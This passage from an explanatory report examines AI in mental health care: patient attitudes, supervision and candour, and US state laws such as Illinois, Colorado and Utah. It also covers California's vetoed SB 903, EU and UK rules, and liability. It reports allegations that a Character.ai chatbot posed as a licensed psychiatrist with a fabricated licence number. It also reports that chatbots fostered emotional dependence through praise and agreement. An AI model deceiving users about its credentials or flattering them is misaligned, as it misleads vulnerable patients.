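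The agreement across these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' questions often presupposed a professional. The OCD interviews contained only one question about AI, which was about physicians or therapists using it to guide treatment, although participants also brought up AI themselves. Townsend and colleagues used the example of an emergency triage system whose findings a practitioner approves, changes or rejects. Picturing a clinician in charge may well have made participants more likely to say that a clinician should be in charge.

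The samples were also selective. Half of the OCD participants were under about 26, more than half lived in California, and nobody confirmed their diagnoses. The Parkinson's workshops required a basic understanding of AI. Interviews like these can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how many patients hold each view. The researchers didn't ask participants to weigh human supervision against drawbacks such as longer waits. Denise might insist on a psychiatrist for her prescription, then change her mind on learning that she would have to wait three weeks for an appointment when the AI could renew it today.

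### Where psychologists draw the line

Italian psychologists divide the work in much the same way. Banfi and Crescentini (2026) interviewed 14 of them between May and July 2025 for *Algorithmic reconfiguration of mental health care*. The psychologists broadly accepted software that scores standard tests, summarises notes and manages appointments, because it saved time for patients. They were hesitant about using AI for diagnosis and case formulation, and often rejected these uses outright. In case formulation, a therapist works out what is causing a patient's problems and what keeps them going.

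One psychologist explained that a diagnosis labels the patient and sets the course of therapy, so a misdiagnosis matters a great deal. Another feared that people who rely on AI from the start would skip steps that traditional training teaches. However, one said AI could be extremely helpful in diagnostics. Banfi and Crescentini take this to mean administering and scoring tests, which would fit the general pattern, but the psychologist may have actually disagreed with the others.

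These psychologists draw a practical line, but they base it more on the type of task than on how well the software performs. They accept note summaries as administrative work, yet a summary that omits Denise's remark about her family can mislead the next clinician as badly as a wrong diagnosis. Software might also be good at some narrow part of diagnosis. A psychologist can test both by checking a sample of the software's summaries against recordings and its diagnostic suggestions against independent assessments.

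Some of the psychologists' distrust had little to do with AI's accuracy. Several objected to online therapy platforms, which match patients to therapists by algorithm and, in their view, pay badly and reduce professional autonomy. One called the platforms "the Ryanair of psychology". Banfi and Crescentini distinguish trust in a person from confidence in a system, and cite research suggesting that one does not automatically lead to the other. Denise might trust her therapist completely and still dislike the platform they meet on.

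Surveys of clinicians reveal more about their attitudes than their behavior. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, 80.6% of physicians with intensive care experience were positive about medical AI, and about 87% agreed that a physician must always be able to understand its results. But more than half said they didn't know where to find reliable information about AI in health care, so much of this optimism probably doesn't rest on knowing how particular systems perform. The respondents were physicians, not therapists or health coaches, whose work depends more on conversation. The most useful questions for a survey of coaches would be which tasks they gave to AI in the past week and how often they changed or discarded the results.

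### Candour and supervision

The research on military personnel and PTSD suggests that people sometimes tell a machine things they would keep from a clinician. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* cites other findings that patients may disclose more when they know they are talking to software. Talking may also help in itself. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people benefited from disclosing their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

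Others are more guarded with AI. Some of the OCD participants trusted health professionals to obey privacy law but doubted that AI would be as secure. One participant thought people might hold back because they could not know how a chatbot would use or interpret what they said.

These reactions are compatible if people care about who will find out and what will happen next. Someone ashamed of a violent intrusive thought may dread seeing a therapist's face change, while someone worried about her job may dread a data breach. A chatbot that reports to a therapist could trouble both. Comparing a machine with a person therefore can't show how candid people will be with a machine when they know a clinician will read the conversation.

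A trial could settle this by randomly assigning users to different forms of supervision and telling them truthfully who would read their conversations. Researchers would then compare what users disclosed with their answers in a later confidential interview. The table shows possible results for 100 users with suicidal thoughts. The figures are invented and assume that software flags 90% of disclosures of these thoughts and that the therapist notices every one she reads.

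| Who reads the conversation | Users who disclose | Disclosures a therapist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 |
| The therapist, but only passages that software flags | 50 | 45 |
| The therapist, in full | 40 | 40 |

Without supervision, users disclose the most to the chatbot, but no therapist sees what they say. If therapists read every conversation, 20 users stop being candid, and they then get ordinary coaching replies or take the subject to a public chatbot. Therapists reach the most people here by reading only flagged passages, but if only 44 users were candid under that arrangement, the therapist would see just under 40 disclosures and full reading would be slightly better. Full reading would also be better for high-risk patients whose therapists need to see conversations that contain no obvious warning.

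A service could help preserve candour by telling Denise before she starts which statements will reach her therapist, how soon, and what the therapist will usually do. If she knows that a dark thought normally leads to a phone call rather than immediate hospital admission, she may be more willing to mention it. The service could let her choose which other conversations to share. Monitoring people secretly could also preserve candour, but it would be worse because it would deceive them about something they care about, and the first unexpected call from a therapist would reveal it.

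### What people say and what they do

Stated preferences often fail to predict use. In their second labelling experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Participants had said they were less willing to follow advice involving AI, but 18.5% of the AI group saved the link, compared with 19.3% of the doctor group and 22.9% of the joint group. These differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link takes only a click, so it shows curiosity more than readiness to act on advice.

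People who say they want a human also use chatbots in large numbers. Mokhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 sample of 499 American adults with mental health conditions, nearly half of whom had used chatbots for psychological support in the past year. The Italian psychologists attributed chatbot use to the cost of care and long waiting lists. One noted that a session costs at least €50, so weekly therapy would take more than a fifth of a €1,000 monthly income. Someone in that position may rely on ChatGPT without trusting it much, in which case high use reflects a lack of other options.

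People who start using a tool also don't always continue. Alves and colleagues cite figures showing that 32% of users of digital health tools in general had stopped after six months, and 50% after more than a year. Some may have got better or reached their goals, so stopping isn't always a sign of distrust. In the Johns Hopkins diabetes trial, more people started and completed the app programme than the human-led one, even though the human-led group was happier.

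Researchers could make the choices they study more realistic by giving each option an actual waiting time and price. A clinic might offer Denise a chatbot tonight, a coach next week or a therapist in three months, and let her switch later. If the clinic recorded why she switched and whether her symptoms improved, it could distinguish patients who had found the help they needed from those who had given up looking for it.

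## Laws and arguments on which decisions must stay with licensed professionals

Illinois law forbids therapy by chatbot, so a clinic there could not offer Denise that choice. A clinic in Utah could, as long as she knew she was talking to an AI. Legislators wrote most of these laws in 2025 and 2026, when there was still little evidence on many of the decisions they cover. How long the laws should last depends on the reasons for them, because better AI would remove some of those reasons but not others.

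### Four arguments for a licensed decision-maker

Supporters of these laws often argue that AI isn't competent to do a clinician's work. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes two associations of psychologists and therapists. They write that AI tools lack clinical judgement and cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice.

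Critics reply that many patients don't have an experienced clinician in the first place. The same analysis cites research in which nearly half of American adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and a shortage of services. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that a ban could prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. Lack of care does harm people, but trials have not yet shown that AI therapy is safe and effective for people in crisis or with severe illness.

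Researchers can at least test whether clinicians are more competent than AI. If AI were shown to make a particular decision better than clinicians do, among the patients it would actually serve, competence would no longer be a reason to reserve that decision for clinicians. Each decision would need its own evidence, so good results with sertraline renewals would not justify letting software decide who needs to be hospitalized.

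Accountability is a separate reason to keep decisions with licensed professionals. A clinician who harms Denise can lose her licence, and Denise can sue her. This gives the clinician a reason to be careful and Denise somewhere to take a complaint. However, a legislature could also require companies to carry insurance, pay fines and withdraw a product after a serious error, and a company may be able to pay more compensation than a therapist can. A clinician's signature also adds little if she approves hundreds of cases a day without time to read them. Stronger liability for companies could meet the accountability argument even if AI never improved, but better AI alone would not, because someone must still answer for rare mistakes.

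Others want to protect the relationship between therapist and patient. In EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association says that technology should enhance this relationship, not replace it. Denise's therapist remembers Denise's quarrel with her daughter, notices when Denise withdraws, and can repair a misunderstanding with her. That repair may itself be part of the treatment. The therapist also has a professional duty to end therapy that no longer helps. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that chatbot companies depend on keeping people engaged, partly through praise and agreement.

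But renewing a prescription hardly depends on a relationship, and someone on a waiting list doesn't have one yet. If the relationship matters because it helps patients recover, the argument would no longer hold once trials showed that patients recovered as well without it. If Denise values being understood by another person for its own sake, trials can't settle the question. That would be a reason to guarantee her a therapist if she wants one, but a poor reason to stop people who prefer a chatbot from using one.

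Finally, a patient may have a right to a person who answers for the decision. If software decides that Denise needs an app rather than a therapist, she may want to know why, point out what it overlooked and speak to someone who can change the decision. She has this interest even if nothing has gone wrong and nobody owes her compensation, so insurance can't satisfy it. More accurate AI can't satisfy it either, because even a correct decision can need explaining to the person it affects.

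This right delays care, and Denise might gladly give it up for help tonight. She should usually be free to do so. For most decisions, a prompt review on request would respect the right without requiring a clinician to approve every case. Review on request is not enough for compulsory admission to hospital, which takes away a person's liberty before any review can begin, or for a patient too ill to ask for one.

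### What eight states allow

National Law Review's comparison of state laws shows that they divide work between AI and licensed professionals differently. In the table, "alone" means that no clinician has to approve each output first, although one may still be responsible for the tool. A dash means that the comparison gives no specific rule.

| State | What AI may do alone | What AI may do with a clinician's approval | What AI may not do |
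|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Schedule appointments and process bills for a professional; provide public self-help that doesn't purport to be therapy | Draft recommendations and treatment plans | Make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations or detect emotions or mental states |
| Nevada | Administrative tasks | — | Provide care that would count as professional mental health care if a person gave it |
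| Utah | Talk with users as a mental health chatbot, if it discloses that it is AI | Renew some prescriptions, in the early stages of state pilots | Pass as human, or use what people write to target most advertising |
| Colorado | Provide wellness tools such as mood monitoring, with a disclosure | Draft recommendations and treatment plans | Hold therapeutic conversations for a provider who isn't taking part live |
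| Maine | — | Draft recommendations and treatment plans | Make independent clinical decisions or replace a qualified professional |
| Rhode Island | — | Limited exceptions only | Determine recommendations or treatment plans, or replace a qualified professional |
| Vermont | — | — | Provide psychotherapy in place of a qualified professional |
| Tennessee | Talk with users, if nobody represents it as a therapist | — | Appear in advertising as a therapist |

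Colorado and Tennessee prohibit companies from representing AI as a therapist, but neither state bans therapy chatbots themselves, according to the National Law Review comparison. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) overstates these laws when it counts both states among five that banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, so a patient there may have to pay for a lawful chatbot herself.

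The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is stricter. A therapist may approve a treatment plan that AI has drafted, but she may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if she reviews the result. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it could cover software that scans Denise's messages for suicidal thoughts, one of the more useful things AI can do between sessions. Legislators may have wanted to prevent software from guessing feelings from a face or voice, but they could have banned that without making it unclear whether safety monitoring is legal.

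The Act's restrictions apply to a "licensed professional", and the definition excludes physicians. A psychologist therefore may not use software to detect Denise's mood, but the clause does not cover her psychiatrist, who is a physician. Taken literally, the definition would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

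Colorado's HB 26-1195, which took effect on 12 August 2026, allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only during a live exchange among the provider, the AI and the client, according to National Law Review. Denise's therapist could try out a chatbot with her in a session but could not assign it as homework, even after promising to read every conversation the next morning. The rule therefore excludes most of the arrangements researchers have tested, including Therabot's, in which staff read the messages afterwards. It also removes a chatbot's main advantage, its availability between sessions.

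The law has exceptions for research under an ethics board and for behavioural health technologies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, provided they carry a disclosure. The FDA exception fits the competence argument well, because a product can gain more freedom by passing a review. Illinois has no such exception, so its ban would remain until legislators changed it, however good the evidence.

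Nevada's law has been in force since 1 July 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada* quotes a provision that applies to a system "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. This wording does not seem to cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, even if Denise talks to it only about her depression. The law may therefore remove apps that clinicians helped design while general chatbots that were not designed for mental health care remain available.

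Utah lets companies offer such apps but regulates how they behave. According to National Law Review's summary, a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before people first use it, again if they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) prohibits companies from using people's messages to choose which ads to show them, except ads for the chatbot itself. These rules protect Denise from some deception and exploitation but don't establish that the chatbot will help her, so Utah has in effect left companies and users to judge whether it is competent.

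### California after the veto

California nearly adopted a law like Colorado's. SB 903, by State Senator Steve Padilla, would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting tasks and banned companies from selling companion chatbots as therapy. The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

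The dispute was mainly about intake. The version that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July prohibited AI from assessing how urgently a person needed therapy or what level of care would suit them. Padilla then agreed to allow this if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. Hospitals and doctors objected that the bill would still restrict tools that direct patients to the right care, and that existing licensing law already prohibited psychotherapy by AI. TechNet, a technology industry group, pointed out that every county in California is short of behavioural health workers.

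Newsom sided with the objectors on screening. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review comparison, he criticised the bill for "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) adds that he found the bill's definitions so broad that they could harm clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. He still praised the bill's aims and invited a narrower version.

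His objection has some merit, but it doesn't require giving up on human review. Suppose 10,000 people a month fill in a clinic's questionnaire and a clinician needs five minutes to approve each result. Approving every result would take about 833 hours a month. Reviewing only the 2,000 people whom the software would send to self-help would take about 167 hours. A bill that required approval only when software offers less care would protect the patients most likely to suffer from a mistake and would take a fifth of the clinicians' time.

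Padilla has said he will introduce a new bill in the session that begins on 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January (CBS News, *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit*, 2026), so another governor will probably decide whether to sign the bill.

Another law, AB 1979, will reserve some decisions for clinicians throughout California health care from 1 January 2027. It will require clinics, health facilities and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement whenever AI informs a patient's care. It will also bar them from using AI to perform a licensed professional's clinical functions independently, or to instruct unlicensed staff in performing them. A clinic would probably violate this ban if it had receptionists read out an AI's questions and follow the AI's decision about who needs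 a therapist. Scheduling and appointment reminders are exempt.

AB 1979 covers less of therapy itself than SB 903 would have, because it has no special rule on therapeutic conversation. Its phrase "reasonable steps" could mean a careful review or just a training video. Both measures also depend on the definition of AI, which in California is a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. They might not cover a fixed table that matches scores to referrals, like the one Kaiser may use, because such a table arguably doesn't infer anything. A law that regulated the decision itself would avoid this gap by requiring a clinician's approval, whether the proposal came from a neural network, a table or a receptionist.

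### One app, sold as a coach and as a therapist

Suppose an app asks Denise about her day, sets her a walking target and, when she calls herself useless, helps her look for evidence against the thought. The company first sells it as a coach for a better mood, then a year later sells the same software as an AI therapist for depression.

In Tennessee, the new advertisement creates the legal problem. The company could go back to calling the app a coach and change nothing else. Colorado also prohibits the therapist label, and it exempts wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat a disorder and that clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The walking target would easily fit this exemption, but the exercise on feeling useless might not, because it comes from CBT.

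Nevada's ban depends on what the company programmed the app to do, and on whether a person doing the same thing would be practising a profession. A person can set someone else a walking target without a licence, but would normally need one to treat Denise's depression with CBT. Renaming the app therefore might not make it lawful.

The Illinois Act could apply to the coach as well. It defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, which is broad enough to cover much coaching. But it exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A workbook is plainly self-help material, but the state or a court would have to decide whether an app that responds to users is too.

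Utah's law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide mental health therapy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. A chatbot that talks like a therapist could therefore be covered whether the company calls it a coach or a therapist. It would be legal under either name if the company followed the rules on disclosure, advertising and privacy.

These differences arise partly because health coaching usually needs no licence, and a software coach starts with the same freedom as a human one. Labels deserve some regulation, since Denise may trust an "AI therapist" more than she should. But when she writes that her family would be better off without her, she needs the same response whatever the company calls the app, and a notice that it is no substitute for clinical care doesn't provide that response.

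A wellness exemption could instead require a company to show that its app recognises signs of illness or danger, stops coaching and connects the user with a person. The company would also have to publish how long this handover takes. Small companies would find this expensive, but they could keep the exemption without meeting these requirements if their apps only counted steps or played guided meditations, because users don't describe their state of mind to such apps.

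California has begun to regulate companion chatbots whether or not the company mentions therapy. SB 243, which passed in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with some exceptions. It requires their operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Another law, SB 1119, requires operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

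### Federal and foreign rules

American federal law also treats similar AI tools differently depending on what they are for and what they do, and the FDA regulates those that count as medical devices. An app sold to treat depression is more likely to need the agency's authorisation than one sold to improve mood. The FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

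This can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Woebot closed its consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people, in 2025. The California committee's analysis attributes the closure to difficulties with the FDA's marketing authorisation rules and to competition from LLMs such as ChatGPT. If people who would have used Woebot now use a general chatbot instead, the FDA's rules may have protected them less than regulators hoped.

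The federal government is also experimenting with a lighter approach. The FDA named the participants in TEMPO, its pilot for digital health devices, on 22 July 2026. National Law Review likens the pilot to Utah's permissive law because it includes an AI device for certain treatments under Medicare. President Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in a December 2025 executive order, but some bills in Congress go in the opposite direction, including the Doctors Not AI Act, which concerns AI in group health plans. Several states already prohibit insurers from letting AI make clinical decisions without a clinician. An insurer's decision can end Denise's therapy, just as her therapist's can.

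Utah can suspend its own licensing rules for a renewal pilot, but it can't suspend federal limits. Holland & Knight point out that federal law generally requires at least one in-person examination before anyone prescribes a controlled substance over the internet.

The European Union's AI Act is broader than the American therapy laws. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions the danger of automation bias. High-risk systems include those used for emergency patient triage and many medical devices that contain AI. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

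A service could comply with the duty without having a clinician approve decisions in advance. Software could act first while trained staff monitor it and can intervene, though Colorado would forbid this arrangement for therapeutic conversation. The duty also does little to ensure that staff have time to intervene.

Britain has no equivalent of the Illinois ban. Under guidance from its medicines and devices regulator, whether a digital mental health product is a medical device depends on what it is for and how much its software does. The company's description of the app therefore matters in Britain too.

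### When a clinician approves a wrong output

Suppose software drafts Denise's treatment plan and leaves out her remark about her family. Her therapist approves the plan between appointments, nobody follows up, and Denise is badly hurt in a suicide attempt. The therapist, the clinic and the software company may each blame the others.

A court would normally ask first whether the therapist took as much care as a reasonable therapist would have. She heard the remark herself, so she would find it hard to blame the draft. That would be even harder in Illinois, where a therapist who uses AI keeps "full responsibility" for its outputs. The rule gives her a reason to check each draft but gives the clinic much less reason to allow time for checking, although the clinic may have chosen the software and set the length of her workday.

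SB 903 would have divided responsibility according to who chose the tool. In the version the committee received, a therapist who picked an AI system for herself was responsible for using it lawfully and appropriately. If her employer had required or authorised the system, the employer had to ensure that it was deployed lawfully, while she still had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. This is fairer than the Illinois rule because it gives some responsibility to the party that controls the workload.

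California's AB 316 prevents developers from escaping liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). A developer can still try to argue that the therapist should have caught the mistake, and that her failure to override the software was a superseding cause (a later event that breaks the link between the developer's fault and the harm).

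AB 2575 would have barred anyone who develops, modifies, selects or deploys such software from making that argument. It would also have protected clinicians from retaliation for relying on an AI's advice or refusing to. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 903. He cited the bill's standard of proof for retaliation and the state labour commissioner's lack of medical expertise, so the veto wasn't a defence of the superseding-cause argument.

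Developers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't be liable for every careless approval, since a clinician may ignore a clear warning. But a company that sells software on the promise that a clinician will catch its mistakes knows that tired clinicians miss some of them. Courts could weigh how obvious the error was and how much time the clinician had. For courts to do this, clinics would need to record what the software displayed, how long the clinician had the plan open and what the clinician changed. Holland & Knight warns that review may offer little protection if it is nominal, comes too late or cannot change the recommendation.

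### When no clinician was involved

If Denise uses a chatbot on her own, she deals directly with the company, with no professional involved. Regulators and families have relied on several areas of law in such cases, and most of their claims remain unproven.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint under licensing law against Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.ai, lets people talk with invented characters. The board alleges that a chatbot named Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a fabricated Pennsylvania licence number and offered to conduct psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight describe this as the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation.

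Character Technologies says its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. The Los Angeles Times reports that the page for another character, "Psychologist", carries a small-print instruction to treat everything it says as fiction. This defence is plausible if a user chose a psychiatrist as a character in a story, but weaker if a distressed person asked whether the psychiatrist was real and received a licence number. Holland & Knight note that in many states claiming a protected title may be enough for a violation, so the board may not need to prove that anyone was harmed.

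Licensing law would be less useful against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but never claims to be a doctor. Some states also count diagnosing an illness or recommending treatment as practising medicine, and a regulator could try to apply that rule to software. Otherwise, an injured user would have to rely on consumer protection law or claim that the product's design was unsafe.

Families filed five lawsuits, settled in January 2026, alleging that conversations with chatbots had contributed to suicides and severe mental health crises among teenagers in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. They alleged that the systems had no protocol for escalating a crisis to a person, did not verify ages, did not notify parents when children spoke of harming themselves, and were designed in a way that encouraged emotional dependence.

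The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether a chatbot company has a legal duty to escalate. Causation would have been one of the hardest points to prove. A teenager in crisis may have had many sources of distress, and the company could argue that the chatbot was only one of them. Clear rules on escalation would help both sides, because a court could start by asking whether the company had followed them.

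Utah has such rules in a limited form. A company has a defence to certain claims under the state's licensing law if it has created and followed a policy for its mental health chatbot and kept the required records (Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* reproduces the text). The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed professionals took part in developing the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it and prevents discrimination against users. A company could meet those conditions and still have nobody on duty when Denise writes at two in the morning.
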